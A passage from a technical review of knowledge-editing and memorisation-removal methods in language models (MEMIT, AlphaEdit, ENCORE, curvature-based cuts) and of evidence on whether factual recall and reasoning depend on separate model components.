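Linear growth also requires the changes to go in the same direction, which Ren and colleagues describe as a worst case. If the signs were random, the total would grow only with √T, where T is the number of edits, so 10,000 edits would multiply it by 100 instead of 10,000.

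Measurements by Ren and colleagues broadly support the assumption about uneven singular values. In layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B, the largest singular value was 194 and the smallest about 0.000003. A value that small may be little more than rounding error, since 32-bit arithmetic is accurate to about one part in ten million of the largest value. The assumption of fixed directions fails over long sequences of edits, because the weak directions drifted quickly. Ren and colleagues argue that this drift makes the real damage worse than the formula predicts. If so, the linear law no longer describes the collapse it was meant to explain.

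A large R_k also matters only if later layers use the direction in question, and the theory makes no claim that they do. To connect it with behaviour, Ren and colleagues correlated the median R_k with editing scores over a sequence of edits. A rank correlation of −1 would mean that scores always fell as R_k rose:

| Rank correlation with R_k | MEMIT | ROME | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| New answers given | −0.96 | −0.86 | −0.20 |
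| Paraphrases | −0.42 (not significant) | −0.86 | 0.64 |
| Unrelated answers unchanged | −0.73 | −0.91 | 0.03 |
| Consequences of the new fact | −0.81 | −0.86 | 0.35 |

The correlations are strong for ROME and for most MEMIT scores, but none is statistically significant for AlphaEdit. The published p-values imply only nine measurement points per method. More importantly, both R_k and the damage tend to rise with the number of edits, so anything else that grows during editing, such as the norm, would show a similar correlation. AlphaEdit may avoid the mechanism, or its scores may have varied too little for a correlation to appear.

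### AlphaEdit: keeping away from protected keys

MEMIT allows some damage to old associations so that the new ones succeed, while AlphaEdit is meant to restrict the update to directions that the old keys don't use.

It starts with the same key covariance as MEMIT, K₀K₀ᵀ, estimated from Wikipedia. The eigenvectors of this matrix are directions in key space, and each eigenvalue measures how heavily the sample used that direction. AlphaEdit keeps the eigenvectors with eigenvalues below 0.01 as the columns of a matrix U and forms the projection P = UUᵀ. Multiplying a vector by P removes everything except its part in the nearly unused directions. For a protected key k₀, Pk₀ is therefore close to zero, and

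(W + ΔP)k₀ ≈ Wk₀.

Whatever Δ is, the output for the protected key stays nearly the same. The method can then drop the term for old knowledge and minimise

‖(W + ΔP)Kₑ − Vₑ‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPKₚ‖²,

where Kₚ holds the keys of earlier edits. The terms fit the new facts, keep the update small and protect the earlier edits. The solution is again a closed formula:

ΔP = RKₑᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + KₑKₑᵀP + I)⁻¹.

Fang and colleagues prove that this leaves the outputs for protected keys unchanged, but the proof requires eigenvalues of exactly zero. A varied sample of text normally leaves no directions with a zero eigenvalue, so the method needs a cut-off. In the two-input memory, AlphaEdit can't change the weights if the cut-off counts the rare direction as used. If it counts the direction as free, the edit changes the weights from [1, 1] to [1, 0] and erases anything else that relied on that direction.

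After 2,000 edits in batches of 100, Llama 3 preferred the new CounterFact answer in 98.9% of cases, compared with 65.7% after MEMIT. But its accuracy on similar subjects fell from 89.5% to 67.9%, a loss the guarantee did not prevent.

Fang and colleagues tested general abilities with MMLU and five language tasks: sentiment, paraphrase, grammar and two tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Llama 3 edited with their method kept its original scores on all six through 3,000 edits, while its scores with other methods were falling towards zero by 2,000.

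Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed most of the editing scores and then continued to 10,000 edits. On a scale from 0 to 1, Llama 3's MMLU score fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1. Its score on BoolQ, a yes-or-no reading test, fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1, mostly after about 5,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan describe the decline under AlphaEdit as gradual rather than catastrophic, but the final BoolQ score suggests that the model had stopped giving usable answers. GPT-J and GPT2-XL seemed more stable, partly because they started so low on several tests.

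Other groups found limits in the same range. In *MEMOIR* (2025), AlphaEdit kept only 2% of its zsRE edits to Llama 3 after 7,000 edits. A likely reason is that free directions run out, because each batch of edits adds its keys to the protected set. Some of the evidence for this is doubtful. Suresh and Hariharan found that CounterFact edit success dropped to about 48% in all four models at 5,000 edits, but GPT-J was back at 98% by 10,000. A faulty run could explain that pattern better than a shortage of directions.

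AlphaEdit's success also depends on the model's design. On Gemma 2 2B, only 45% of CounterFact edits succeeded. Suresh and Hariharan attribute this to an extra step in Gemma that rescales the MLP layer's output, so that a change to the matrix doesn't pass directly into the hidden state. They report that AlphaEdit also failed on Phi-3, but their unedited Phi-3 gave "Paris" and "Berlin" nearly equal probabilities in a basic check, which suggests a problem with the setup.

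### ENCORE and later methods

ENCORE, the method of Gupta and colleagues, changes MEMIT in two places. To prevent overfitting, it stops the search for a value as soon as the new answer is the most probable next token in all the contexts used for the search. To limit norm growth, it adds a penalty λₙ‖Δ‖² on the size of the weight change. The update becomes

Δ = RKₑᵀ(λKKᵀ + KₑKₑᵀ + λₙI)⁻¹,

where KKᵀ here stands for the average over the sample. The only new term, λₙI, makes a change in any direction costly, including the rare ones that MEMIT leaves almost unprotected. In the two-input memory, a penalty of 9 leaves the rare weight at 0.82 instead of 0.005. The price is a weaker edit, since the output falls only from 2 to 1.80.

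These are the CounterFact scores for Llama 3 8B after 10,000 edits in batches of 100:

| Scores in per cent | New answer preferred | Same, for paraphrases | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 49.7 | 49.3 | 51.3 |
| with early stopping | 65.8 | 57.6 | 50.3 |
| with the norm penalty | 85.7 | 77.1 | 58.5 |
| ENCORE (both) | 88.8 | 78.2 | 60.1 |

After every 1,000 edits, Gupta and colleagues also ran the six general tasks that Fang and colleagues used, and they report no noticeable loss through 10,000 edits. On Llama 2 the norm penalty accounted for most of the improvement, while Llama 3 needed both changes. This is stronger evidence for their explanation than a correlation would be, because the damage shrank when they altered the suspected causes. It doesn't settle whether the norm itself causes the damage, since the penalty also limits every other effect of a large weight change.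 *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization*, the published version of the work, names the same two causes.

Newer methods have handled more edits. *HiEdit* (2026) reports that after 20,000 sequential zsRE edits, Llama 3 8B's average score on six general language tasks was comparable to the unedited model's. After 15,000 edits with MEMOIR, a model still gave 87% of the new answers and kept 98% of its unrelated answers. *UltraEdit* (2025) reports stable editing scores through two million edits. With *EngramEdit* (2026), a model kept over 96% of its average score on six general tasks after 5,000 edits, but the method changes a separate memory table, so this result can't show how much editing MLP weights can take.

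### What a successful repair implies

MEMIT and ENCORE changed the same 10,000 facts in the same model on the same schedule. MEMIT broke the model, while ENCORE left its six general scores roughly unchanged, so changing that many facts doesn't inevitably cause the damage. The failures of MEMIT and ROME are therefore weak evidence against the separability hypothesis, which requires only that some harmless change exists.

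Norm growth further weakens the case against separability. If five layers supply 85% of what reaches the end of the network, the model will fail at reasoning no matter which weights it uses to reason. The failure is therefore not evidence for or against facts and reasoning sharing weights.

These results don't establish the hypothesis, because five of the six tasks behind the claims for AlphaEdit and ENCORE involve labeling one or two short texts, and the sixth is MMLU. A model could pass them all after losing the ability to carry out a long calculation. Models edited with AlphaEdit did well on competition mathematics after only 100 edits, but had trouble with the consequences of supplied facts after 1,000.

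The repaired methods also replaced facts instead of erasing them. CounterFact counts an edit as successful when the new answer is more probable than the old one, which doesn't measure how much of the old one remains. Adapting AlphaEdit to erasure may be difficult, because the Wikipedia text that defines its protected keys contains many of the facts LaW was meant to remove. If a fact's key lay entirely within the protected directions, AlphaEdit couldn't erase it.

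ENCORE's penalty doesn't conflict with erasure in this way, so it could be applied while erasing facts in bulk from Llama 3, and the edited model could then be tested on written mathematics and open-book questions. No one appears to have run that experiment.

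## What is lost when memorised content is cut out of MLP weights?

MEMIT and LaW both start from a list of facts to change. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) used no such list. They looked for the parts of the MLP weights that a model uses to recite its training text, set those parts to zero, and tested the model on logic, reading, facts and mathematics. Their main model was OLMo-2 7B, whose training data are public, so they could check what it had memorised.

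### Why memorised text lies in flat directions

A model's loss measures how badly it predicts text. Curvature measures how sharply the loss bends as the weights move in a given direction. Earlier researchers found that the loss on a single memorised passage is sharply curved, because a small change to the right weights can stop the model from reciting the passage correctly.

Averaging over many examples reverses this. Suppose one direction in weight space matters to only one passage in 1,000, with a curvature of 100 for that passage and 0 for the others. Its average curvature is 0.1. Another direction matters mildly to every passage, with a curvature of 1 each time, so its average is 1, ten times as high. Ranking directions by average curvature should therefore put those that matter to many passages at the top and those that store individual memorised passages at the bottom. But abilities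 that few texts require will also have low average curvature, so they will rank near the bottom too.

The exact curvatures are too many to compute. For a matrix with p rows and q columns there are (pq)² of them, or a trillion for a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix. Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). For one token, let a be the vector that enters the matrix and g the gradient of the loss at the vector that leaves it. The gradient for the matrix itself is then gaᵀ. The average curvature, measured by the Fisher information matrix F, is the average of ggᵀ ⊗ aaᵀ over all tokens, where ⊗ multiplies every entry of one matrix by the whole of the other. K-FAC averages the two factors separately:

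F ≈ G ⊗ A, where G = E[ggᵀ] and A = E[aaᵀ].

This approximation would be exact if inputs and gradients were independent, and it reduces the trillion numbers to two million. A is the same kind of matrix as MEMIT's key covariance and records which input directions ordinary text uses. G records how much a change in the matrix's output affects the prediction, which MEMIT doesn't measure. Merullo and colleagues estimated A and G from about 20 million tokens of training text.

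### Making the cut

Let u₁, u₂, … be the eigenvectors of G, with eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, …, and let v₁, v₂, … be those of A, with eigenvalues μ₁, μ₂, …. Any weight matrix W is a sum of simple components, one for each pair:

W = Σ Cᵢⱼuᵢvⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ.

The curvature of each component is λᵢμⱼ. The edit keeps components in order of decreasing curvature until they account for a chosen share of the total, and sets the coefficients of the rest to zero. For example, if the eigenvalues are 8 and 2 for G and 9 and 1 for A, the four curvatures are 72, 18, 8 and 2. Keeping 60% of the total leaves only the first component, and keeping 90% leaves the first two. The size of Cᵢⱼ doesn't matter, so the edit can remove a large coefficient if the model makes little use of that component on ordinary text.

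In OLMo-2 7B, which has 32 layers, Merullo and colleagues kept 60% of the curvature in layers 23, 24 and 25. The model's gated MLPs multiply the results of two input matrices together before applying the output matrix. The edit changed both input matrices but not the output matrix, the one MEMIT and LaW change.

Those methods are still closely connected to removal, because MEMIT puts most of its changes into input directions that ordinary text rarely uses, and AlphaEdit tries to put all of them there. Emptying such directions can show what a model had stored in them.

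### How much recitation disappeared

The first test set contained 1,000 training passages that the model could continue word for word for 48 tokens. Half were used to choose the layers and the strength of the cut, and the other half to check the result. A second set of 512 famous quotations was not used for tuning.

| | Training passages recited exactly (%) | Quotations recited exactly (%) | Perplexity on other text |
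|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 99.9 | 99.9 | 19.0 |
| Curvature edit | 3.4 | 16.1 | 22.8 |
| Rank reduction | 3.0 | 17.5 | 22.5 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0 | 60.0 | 23.6 |

BalancedSubnet is an unlearning method that trains a mask to switch off the weights behind a list of passages. It suppressed training passages well but left most of the quotations. The curvature edit suppressed both, though not completely. Altering the positions of the prompts doubled the average length of exact recitation from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. The edit raised perplexity on other text by 20%, compared with 9% and 12% after LaW's largest washes, although the models and texts were different.

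Rank reduction is a simpler cut that needs no data. It splits a matrix into components ordered by size and drops the smallest. Merullo and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Sharma, Ash and Misra whose title presents rank reduction in selected layers as a way to improve reasoning. They also note that such cuts can produce text with missing function words, which benchmarks don't detect. In their experiments, rank reduction removed recitation about as well as the curvature edit, so much of the effect may not depend on measuring curvature. The published ability scores cover only the curvature edit and BalancedSubnet, so they don't show how well OLMo-2 reasons after rank reduction.

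### What the model could still do

The curvature edit affected different kinds of tasks very unequally:

| Kind of task | Share of the original score kept (%) |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106 |
| Open-book questions | 93–99 |
| Closed-book questions | 74–86 |
| Mathematics | 66–74 |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16 |

Apart from mathematics, this is the order that the separability hypothesis predicts. The most useful comparison comes from TriviaQA, whose quiz questions the model answered with and without the relevant Wikipedia page. The edit lowered the score from 78.0% to 64.8% without the page, but only from 76.0% to 72.0% with it. The page had not helped the unedited model, presumably because that model could already recall many of the answers. After the edit, the page raised the score by about seven points, so the model could often find answers there that it could no longer recall.

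The logic results are less solid because several of the tests had a floor effect: the model was already close to guessing before the edit, so its score had little room to fall. In one kind of task, people swap objects and the model must say who ends up with which. The score rose from 34.8% to 37.2% with three objects, where guessing gives about 33%, and from 15.2% to 16.8% with seven, where guessing gives about 14%. Other tests had more room to fall. On ordering puzzles with five objects, the score stayed at 40.4%, twice the guessing rate. On puzzles about who is lying, it went from 82.4% to 82.8%, where guessing gives 50%.

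The largest improvement was on Boolean expressions, from 76.4% to 81.2%, a difference of about 12 questions out of 250 that could be due to chance. Merullo and colleagues illustrate the improvement with the expression "False or not (True) and False", whose value is False. The unedited model answered True and the edited one answered False. But in its working, the edited model groups the expression wrongly and evaluates "False or not (True)" as True. These two errors happen to leave the final answer correct, so the example is not evidence of better reasoning.

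The losses on BIG-Bench Hard, which contains all of these puzzles, are concentrated in tasks with numbers. The average over its 27 tasks fell by 2.4 points, and three tasks account for about three-quarters of the net loss:

| Accuracy in per cent | Before | After the curvature edit | After BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2 | 11.6 | 27.2 |
| Counting objects | 62.4 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
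| Following directions | 70.8 | 62.4 | 66.4 |

Counting got worse under both methods, so it may be sensitive to many kinds of damage. Arithmetic collapsed only under the curvature edit.

MMLU-Pro scores follow a similar pattern by subject. The mathematics score fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, and business, chemistry and physics, which also involve calculation, lost between 3.7 and 5.7 points. History lost only 1.6 points and law 1.3, although both depend on stored knowledge. Health is an exception, with a loss of 4.4 points.

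### Which facts survived

The edit removed far fewer facts than passages. On a set of 26 factual relations, such as countries and their capitals, accuracy fell only from 74.9% to 64.4%. Accuracy on common relations, such as a country's largest city, changed by a few points at most. Accuracy on the rarest relations fell sharply, dropping by 78% of its original value for companies and their chief executives. The ranking from common to rare is approximate, because Merullo and colleagues took it from an earlier OLMo model trained on different data.

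Loss curvature plausibly explains why frequently repeated facts survive the cut: they rely on directions that thousands of training examples share, and those directions rank higher. This could be useful for removing private details, which are usually rare. But the separability hypothesis first requires that the model can no longer produce the facts, and OLMo-2 still produced most of them. Its logic scores therefore show that reasoning can survive the loss of verbatim recitation, not that it can survive the loss of factual knowledge in general.

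The result also depends on settings that Merullo and colleagues chose by testing different layers and edit strengths on known memorised passages. They repeated the recitation tests on a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2, but the ability scores come only from the 7B model. They don't claim the removal is permanent, and they expect that further training could bring some memories back. Goodfire's plain-language account of the work, *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, acknowledges that the edit can be heavy-handed.

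### The sheep problem

One GSM8K problem illustrates how the editing damaged the model's mathematics. Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The task is to find the total. The unedited model calculated 80 for Charleston and 160 for Toulouse, then wrote 20 + 80 + 160 = 260. The edited model wrote the same sentences and set up the same sum, but gave the result as 220.

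OLMo-2 set up the right sum but added it incorrectly, whereas Llama 2 left out a month in the downloads problem but added the remaining numbers correctly.

Goodfire attributes the losses on mathematics benchmarks largely to slips like this one, but doesn't count them. A rough calculation suggests that slips could explain the whole decline. The edited model kept at most 74% of its score on SimpleMath, a test of single additions and subtractions of two-digit numbers. If each calculation in a word problem suffered the same loss, the model would keep at most 0.74³, or 41%, of its success rate on problems with three calculations. It kept 66% of its score on GSM8K, a test made up of word problems. The calculations in word problems are probably easier than those in SimpleMath, and the model may have lost some reasoning ability as well.

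### Are sums stored or computed?

Merullo and colleagues suggest two explanations for the damage to arithmetic. The model may have memorised sums as it memorised passages, or it may compute them with precise mechanisms that it uses on few texts. Research on how models add suggests that they compute sums, though researchers disagree about what kind of computation they use.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) describes a position between the two. The researchers studied four models, including GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, and found that about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for most of Llama 3 8B's arithmetic. Most of these neurons follow simple rules. For the problem 226 − 68, one neuron fires because the result lies between 150 and 180, and others respond to patterns such as an even first number. Each neuron slightly raises the scores of the answers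 that fit its rule, and the model answers 158 because that number fits many rules at once.

Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". The rules resemble stored facts in form because each neuron pairs an input pattern with likely outputs, as in the key-value account of MLP layers, but the model hasn't stored the sums themselves. The rules are also fragile. When the experimenters switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on problems that fit the rule fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95%.

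Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argue that language models add using a real algorithm. They found that GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B represent a number by its position on several circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, and on a straight line for its overall size. The models add numbers by adding turns around the circles, as on a clock. For 7 + 5, seven-tenths of a turn plus five-tenths on the circle of period 10 ends at the position for a last digit of 2. The circle of period 100 ends at 12 hundredths of a turn, which gives the tens digit.

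In GPT-J, attention heads bring the two numbers to the last token, MLP layers 14 to 18 combine them, and layers 19 to 27 turn the result into an answer. About 1% of the neurons were enough to solve 80% of the problems. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the role of the circular patterns that represent numbers by replacing internal states with fitted versions, but they couldn't identify the exact operation that combines the two numbers.

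The two accounts may partly describe the same neurons. For example, a neuron that fires for even numbers follows one of Nikankin's rules and also responds to position on the circle of period 2. In both accounts, arithmetic depends on a small share of MLP neurons, and neither account supports the idea that the model stores a table of memorised sums.

Later work adds evidence that models compute sums rather than recall them. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) identifies 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B that help add numbers, months, weekdays and hours. Asked which month is six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers turn 14 into February. To show this, the researchers copied part of the model's internal state from the month question into an ordinary addition prompt, and the model output 14. A table of memorised sums wouldn't be expected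 to work for calendar questions too. Yet these neurons make up only 0.2% of their MLP layer, so a cut that removes rarely used components could easily damage them.

If OLMo-2 adds in a similar way, the arithmetic ability it lost was not memorised content. The curvature ranking measures how widely a model uses a component, so a rare fact and a specialised calculation can both score low. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that low-curvature directions might contain sophisticated structure of this kind.

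Another possibility is that the edited OLMo-2 still computes the right sum but fails to turn it into the right token. The edit changed layers 23 to 25, while GPT-J and Llama combine the numbers by about layer 18. Feucht and colleagues saw this kind of failure in an unedited Llama. For month questions it answered wrongly, such as twenty months after October, copying its internal state into an addition prompt still produced the correct sum in 63% of cases. Applying the same test to the edited OLMo-2 would show whether it still computes the correct sums.

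Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, also found correct sums behind wrong answers when Qwen3-4B added three ten-digit numbers. In their account, the model estimates how much the digits to the right will carry over, and noise sometimes pushes the estimate across a whole number. A true value of 0.97, which should carry nothing, then becomes a carry of 1 and makes a digit wrong by one. The edited OLMo-2 gave 220 instead of 260, an error of four in the tens digit, so this kind of carry error can't explain its answer to the sheep problem.

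Research on addition also offers a better test for LaW than GSM8K, which was too hard for GPT-J. In Kantamneni and Tegmark's experiments, GPT-J solved 80.5% of additions with numbers up to 99. Running the same test before and after a wash would have shown whether removing 34,600 facts harmed its ability to calculate. Narrow circuits might also explain why GSM8K scores fell early when researchers edited Llama 2 with MEMIT, although addition was the part that survived in the downloads problem.

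### When a cut improves the model

Removing low-curvature components sometimes improves a model's accuracy. Merullo and colleagues trained an image classifier on photographs, 10% of which had random labels that the model had to memorise. After they removed the low-curvature components, the share of those images given their memorised labels fell from 81.6% to 3.5%, and the share given their true labels rose from 10.5% to 66.5%. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. Rank reduction removed the memorised labels equally well but raised accuracy on new images only to 67.8%.

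Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, followed this up in small models, where they could compute each layer's Fisher matrix without K-FAC. In one experiment, a three-block transformer read pairs of inputs and outputs produced by a hidden linear rule and had to predict the next output. It first learned to infer new rules, then got worse at this as it memorised the rules in its training set. Cutting low-curvature components from the second block's MLP restored about half of the lost ability but made the model worse on the memorised rules. The same kind of cut in that block's attention layer made it worse on both new and memorised rules.

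In their image experiments, the result depended on which layer was cut. The researchers made a classifier memorise 500 images of random noise. A cut to the first layer could reduce accuracy on the noise images to below 30% while preserving nearly all the accuracy on real photographs. No cut to the last layer did both. With wrongly labelled photographs, the separation across the whole network was clear when the researchers computed the curvature from correctly labelled images, but broke down when they included the wrong labels.

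Bernstein and colleagues also solved a simple linear case that helps to explain why the image models improved while OLMo-2 lost arithmetic. Each of n training examples has r informative features and d "barcode" features, which are random but let the model tell examples apart. Training on partly wrong labels gives the barcodes some weight. Deleting that weight lowers the expected squared error on new examples by

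σ²d/(n − r − d − 1),

where σ² is the variance of the label noise. With 1,000 examples, 10 informative features and 100 barcodes, the gain is about 11% of σ². With no wrong labels, it is zero. In practice a cut may also remove informative features if they are too weak to stand out from the barcodes, and then it can do more harm than good. Arithmetic in OLMo-2 may be a useful feature of this weak kind.

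Even a successful cut doesn't prove that memory and reasoning work independently. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a four-layer transformer on four-digit additions, 5% of which had wrong answers. The model memorised the wrong answers but still computed the right ones. At layer 2, the researchers could read the correct first digit from the hidden states for about half of the wrongly labelled additions, and the memorised digit for only about a tenth. At the next layer, the memorised digit had almost completely replaced the correct one.

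They also trained a model on questions such as who Adam's mentor has a crush on, again with some wrong answers. When they removed the mentor's identity from the hidden states, the model got worse at recalling even the wrong answers, which it could in principle have memorised without working out who the mentor was. Memorisation in these models relied on reasoning, so it might be possible to remove the memorised answers and keep the reasoning, but damaging the reasoning would also impair recall of those answers.

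## Do recall and reasoning run through different layers and components?

When Wang and colleagues erased facts with LaW, recall collapsed and reasoning scores mostly held. This is a single dissociation, in which one intervention harms one ability much more than another. On its own, a single dissociation is weak evidence that the two abilities depend on different parts of a model, because the test of the less affected ability may be easier or less sensitive to damage.

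Suppose recall and reasoning both depend on one resource, such as the precision of the hidden states, but recall needs at least 90% of that precision and reasoning needs only 70%. An edit that leaves 80% would destroy recall and spare reasoning, even though both use the same resource. No edit to that resource could do the reverse, because any loss that stopped reasoning would also stop recall. A double dissociation rules out this explanation because it includes a second intervention that harms reasoning and spares recall.

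LaW has no second intervention. It also targeted a list of facts, and a good wash should spare unlisted facts as well as reasoning. So even a perfect wash would separate the listed facts from everything else in the model, not recall from reasoning.

### Layers, directions and behaviour

The claim that knowledge and reasoning are separable can mean at least three things. Recall and reasoning might depend on different layers, or on different attention heads and MLP layers. They might share a matrix but use different input directions in it. Or it might only be possible to find some edit that removes the facts without changing the reasoning scores. Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for another.

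An edit can erase a fact without affecting a reasoning step even when both use the same layer, as the two-input memory from the worked example shows. With weights [1, 1], a fact with the key (1, 1) produces an output of 2, and a reasoning step with the key (1, 0) produces an output of 1. The keys overlap, and both pass through the same matrix. Changing the weights to [1, −1] reduces the fact's output to 0 and leaves the reasoning step's output at 1.

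In general, an edit Δ leaves the outputs for a set of reasoning keys Kᵣ unchanged if ΔKᵣ = 0. It can still change the output for a fact's key if that key is not a weighted sum of the reasoning keys. If reasoning also used the key (0, 1) in the example, no edit could change the fact while leaving the outputs for both reasoning keys unchanged.

### A double dissociation in one model

*Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* reports a result of the right form. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers, 30 recall questions and 30 reasoning questions. Some of the reasoning questions were linguistic puzzles, in which the model sees a few Chickasaw sentences with English translations and has to translate new ones. They compared the model's internal activity on the two sets, picked out the layers, heads and neurons that differed most, and disabled them:

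| Change in accuracy, in per cent | Recall | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall components disabled | −15 | −2 |
| Reasoning components disabled | −3 | −14 |
| Random components disabled | −2 | −2 |

The researchers place recall mainly in layers 0 to 6 and reasoning in layers 17 to 27. They also report that 74% of attention heads specialise, but the share falls to about 58% without the 125 "mixed" heads among the 583 they counted. Roughly a third of the MLP neurons met a strict criterion for preferring one task, with clusters around layers 4 and 22.

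The effects are small for a test of only 30 questions. A loss of 15% is four or five questions, and a loss of 2% is less than one, so the figures are presumably averages over several runs. The abstract mentions Llama and Mistral models, but the experiments described used only Qwen. The cross-validated list of layers also conflicts with the account that recall happens in early layers and reasoning in late ones, since it assigns layers 1, 2 and 18 to reasoning and layers 17, 19 and 25 to recall.

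The recall and reasoning prompts also differ in length and wording, so components that respond differently to them may be responding to those differences. For example, one recall prompt asks for the capital of France. Its reasoning partner states that Paris is the capital of France and France is in Europe, then asks which continent Paris is in. The reasoning prompt is nearly three times as long, and a model can answer it from memory without using the stated facts.

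*Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (November 2026) measured how many entries of the hidden state were close to zero in the lowest layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, across 24 benchmarks. Knowledge and reasoning benchmarks did not differ significantly, either with the original prompts (p = 0.19) or when every prompt ended with "Answer:" (p = 0.21). But adding "Answer:" changed the order of the benchmarks considerably, with a rank correlation of only 0.37 between the old and new orders. The Qwen study of recall and reasoning also took its measurements at the last token of the prompt.

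The researchers did find a difference when they trained simple classifiers to read the correct multiple-choice option from the hidden states before the model answered. For Qwen, the best classifier beat the strategy of always guessing the commonest option by these margins:

| Benchmark | Main demand | Margin in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Knowledge | 69 |
| BioMixQA | Knowledge | 22 |
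| LogiQA | Reasoning | 18 |
| MathQA | Reasoning | 11 |

Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo-3 7B stayed close to the guessing baseline on both reasoning tests. The contrast remained when the researchers changed the prompt templates. But it may reflect when an answer becomes available more than where the model produces it, because a model can have a fact ready before it writes anything but may need to write out a calculation to get the result. The researchers did not disable any part of the models and claim only an association, so the study offers no causal evidence for separate layers.

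### Removing mathematics instead of facts

Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Math Neurosurgery*, tried the opposite of knowledge washing. They wanted to delete a model's mathematics and keep the rest. For every weight in the attention and MLP layers, they calculated a score,

Sᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ| · ‖Xⱼ‖,

where Xⱼ collects the values that input j takes over the sample text. A weight of 0.5 on an input of size 4 scores 2, and a weight of 2 on an input of size 0.5 scores only 1. They listed the highest-scoring weights for word problems, made a second list for general questions or reading comprehension, and set to zero the weights that appeared only on the mathematics list.

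In Llama 3.2 1B, removing 1.5% to 1.8% of the parameters this way eliminated nearly all of the model's ability on GSM8K. Scores on MMLU and on RACE, a reading test, fell about as much as they did after random pruning. Christ and colleagues found the same pattern in four other models of up to 8 billion parameters.

Some of this selectivity comes from the design, because the method exempts weights that matter for MMLU or RACE. Tests that played no part in choosing the weights are a better check. Among these, performance mostly held on HellaSwag and two other commonsense tests but collapsed on three further mathematics tests.

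The tests may still differ in their sensitivity to general damage. GSM8K requires a chain of written steps, which modest damage could ruin while hardly affecting multiple-choice answers. After pruning, the 1-billion-parameter model's answer to a sample problem became incoherent. However, scores also collapsed on MathQA, a multiple-choice mathematics test, so the format can't fully explain the drop in mathematics scores.

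Christ and colleagues also multiplied the mathematics weights by a factor between 1.01 and 1.1, which raised GSM8K scores by three to six points and left other scores unchanged. Fragility would not easily explain this gain, but the evidence for the gain is weaker than the evidence for the loss. They tested on 200 problems, which gives a score near 50% a standard error of about 3.5 points, and they reported the best of several settings.

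The mathematics weights were spread almost evenly over the model's blocks, which is evidence against a separate set of reasoning layers. Most of the top-scoring weights for mathematics also scored highly for other abilities. When Christ and colleagues removed all the top-scoring mathematics weights, including the shared ones, the models lost their other abilities too. This suggests that mathematics uses some weights of its own but shares many more with other abilities.

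This result and LaW's come from different models and different tests, so together they don't establish a double dissociation. That would require applying both interventions to the same model and using the same recall and reasoning tests each time.

### Different neurons in the same layers

In the largest study of this kind, *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each item came in two versions with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They scored each MLP neuron by multiplying the difference in its activation between the versions by the effect of a small change in that activation on the answer. They then took the top 0.1% of neurons for one task, replaced their activations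 with those from the other version of the problem, and tested the model on every other task.

| Neurons taken from | Loss on other tasks in the same domain (%) | Loss on other domains (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | Under 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Whichever domain the neurons came from, the damage stayed mostly within that domain, so the results form a set of double dissociations. The models solved 81% to 85% of the items in each domain beforehand, so no domain had a floor effect. The important neurons for all four domains were in the same middle and late layers, though language neurons were also common in early layers. Since each MLP neuron is one entry of the key, the study is evidence for separate directions and against separate layers.

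The four domains did not include factual recall. Han, Andreas and colleagues also found that GPT-2, which did no better than chance on the reasoning tasks, separated language from the three kinds of reasoning but did not separate those three from each other. LaW's smaller model, GPT2-XL, is from the same family, so washing it may show little about how stronger models organise reasoning.

Comparing recall with reasoning also requires comparing tasks within each domain, because almost any two tasks can look separate. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, extracted circuits for ten tasks in five models. A circuit is a small part of the network that can still perform a task when researchers disrupt the rest. Circuits for grammar-like tasks overlapped little with one another, as well as with circuits for tasks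 such as recall and mathematics. Low overlap between one recall task and one reasoning task is therefore not evidence of a general boundary. Hanna and colleagues did find a divide when they tested whether a circuit for one task could perform another.

They also warn against setting activations to zero, as the Qwen study did in some of its interventions. Activations are rarely zero in normal use, so zeroing them can impair the model regardless of what the disabled part does. Han, Andreas and colleagues avoided this by substituting activations from a similar problem.

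*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) also reports that arithmetic circuits do not interact causally with circuits for parsing sentences of similar complexity. This is evidence that arithmetic and language are separate, but it does not show whether factual recall shares circuits with either.

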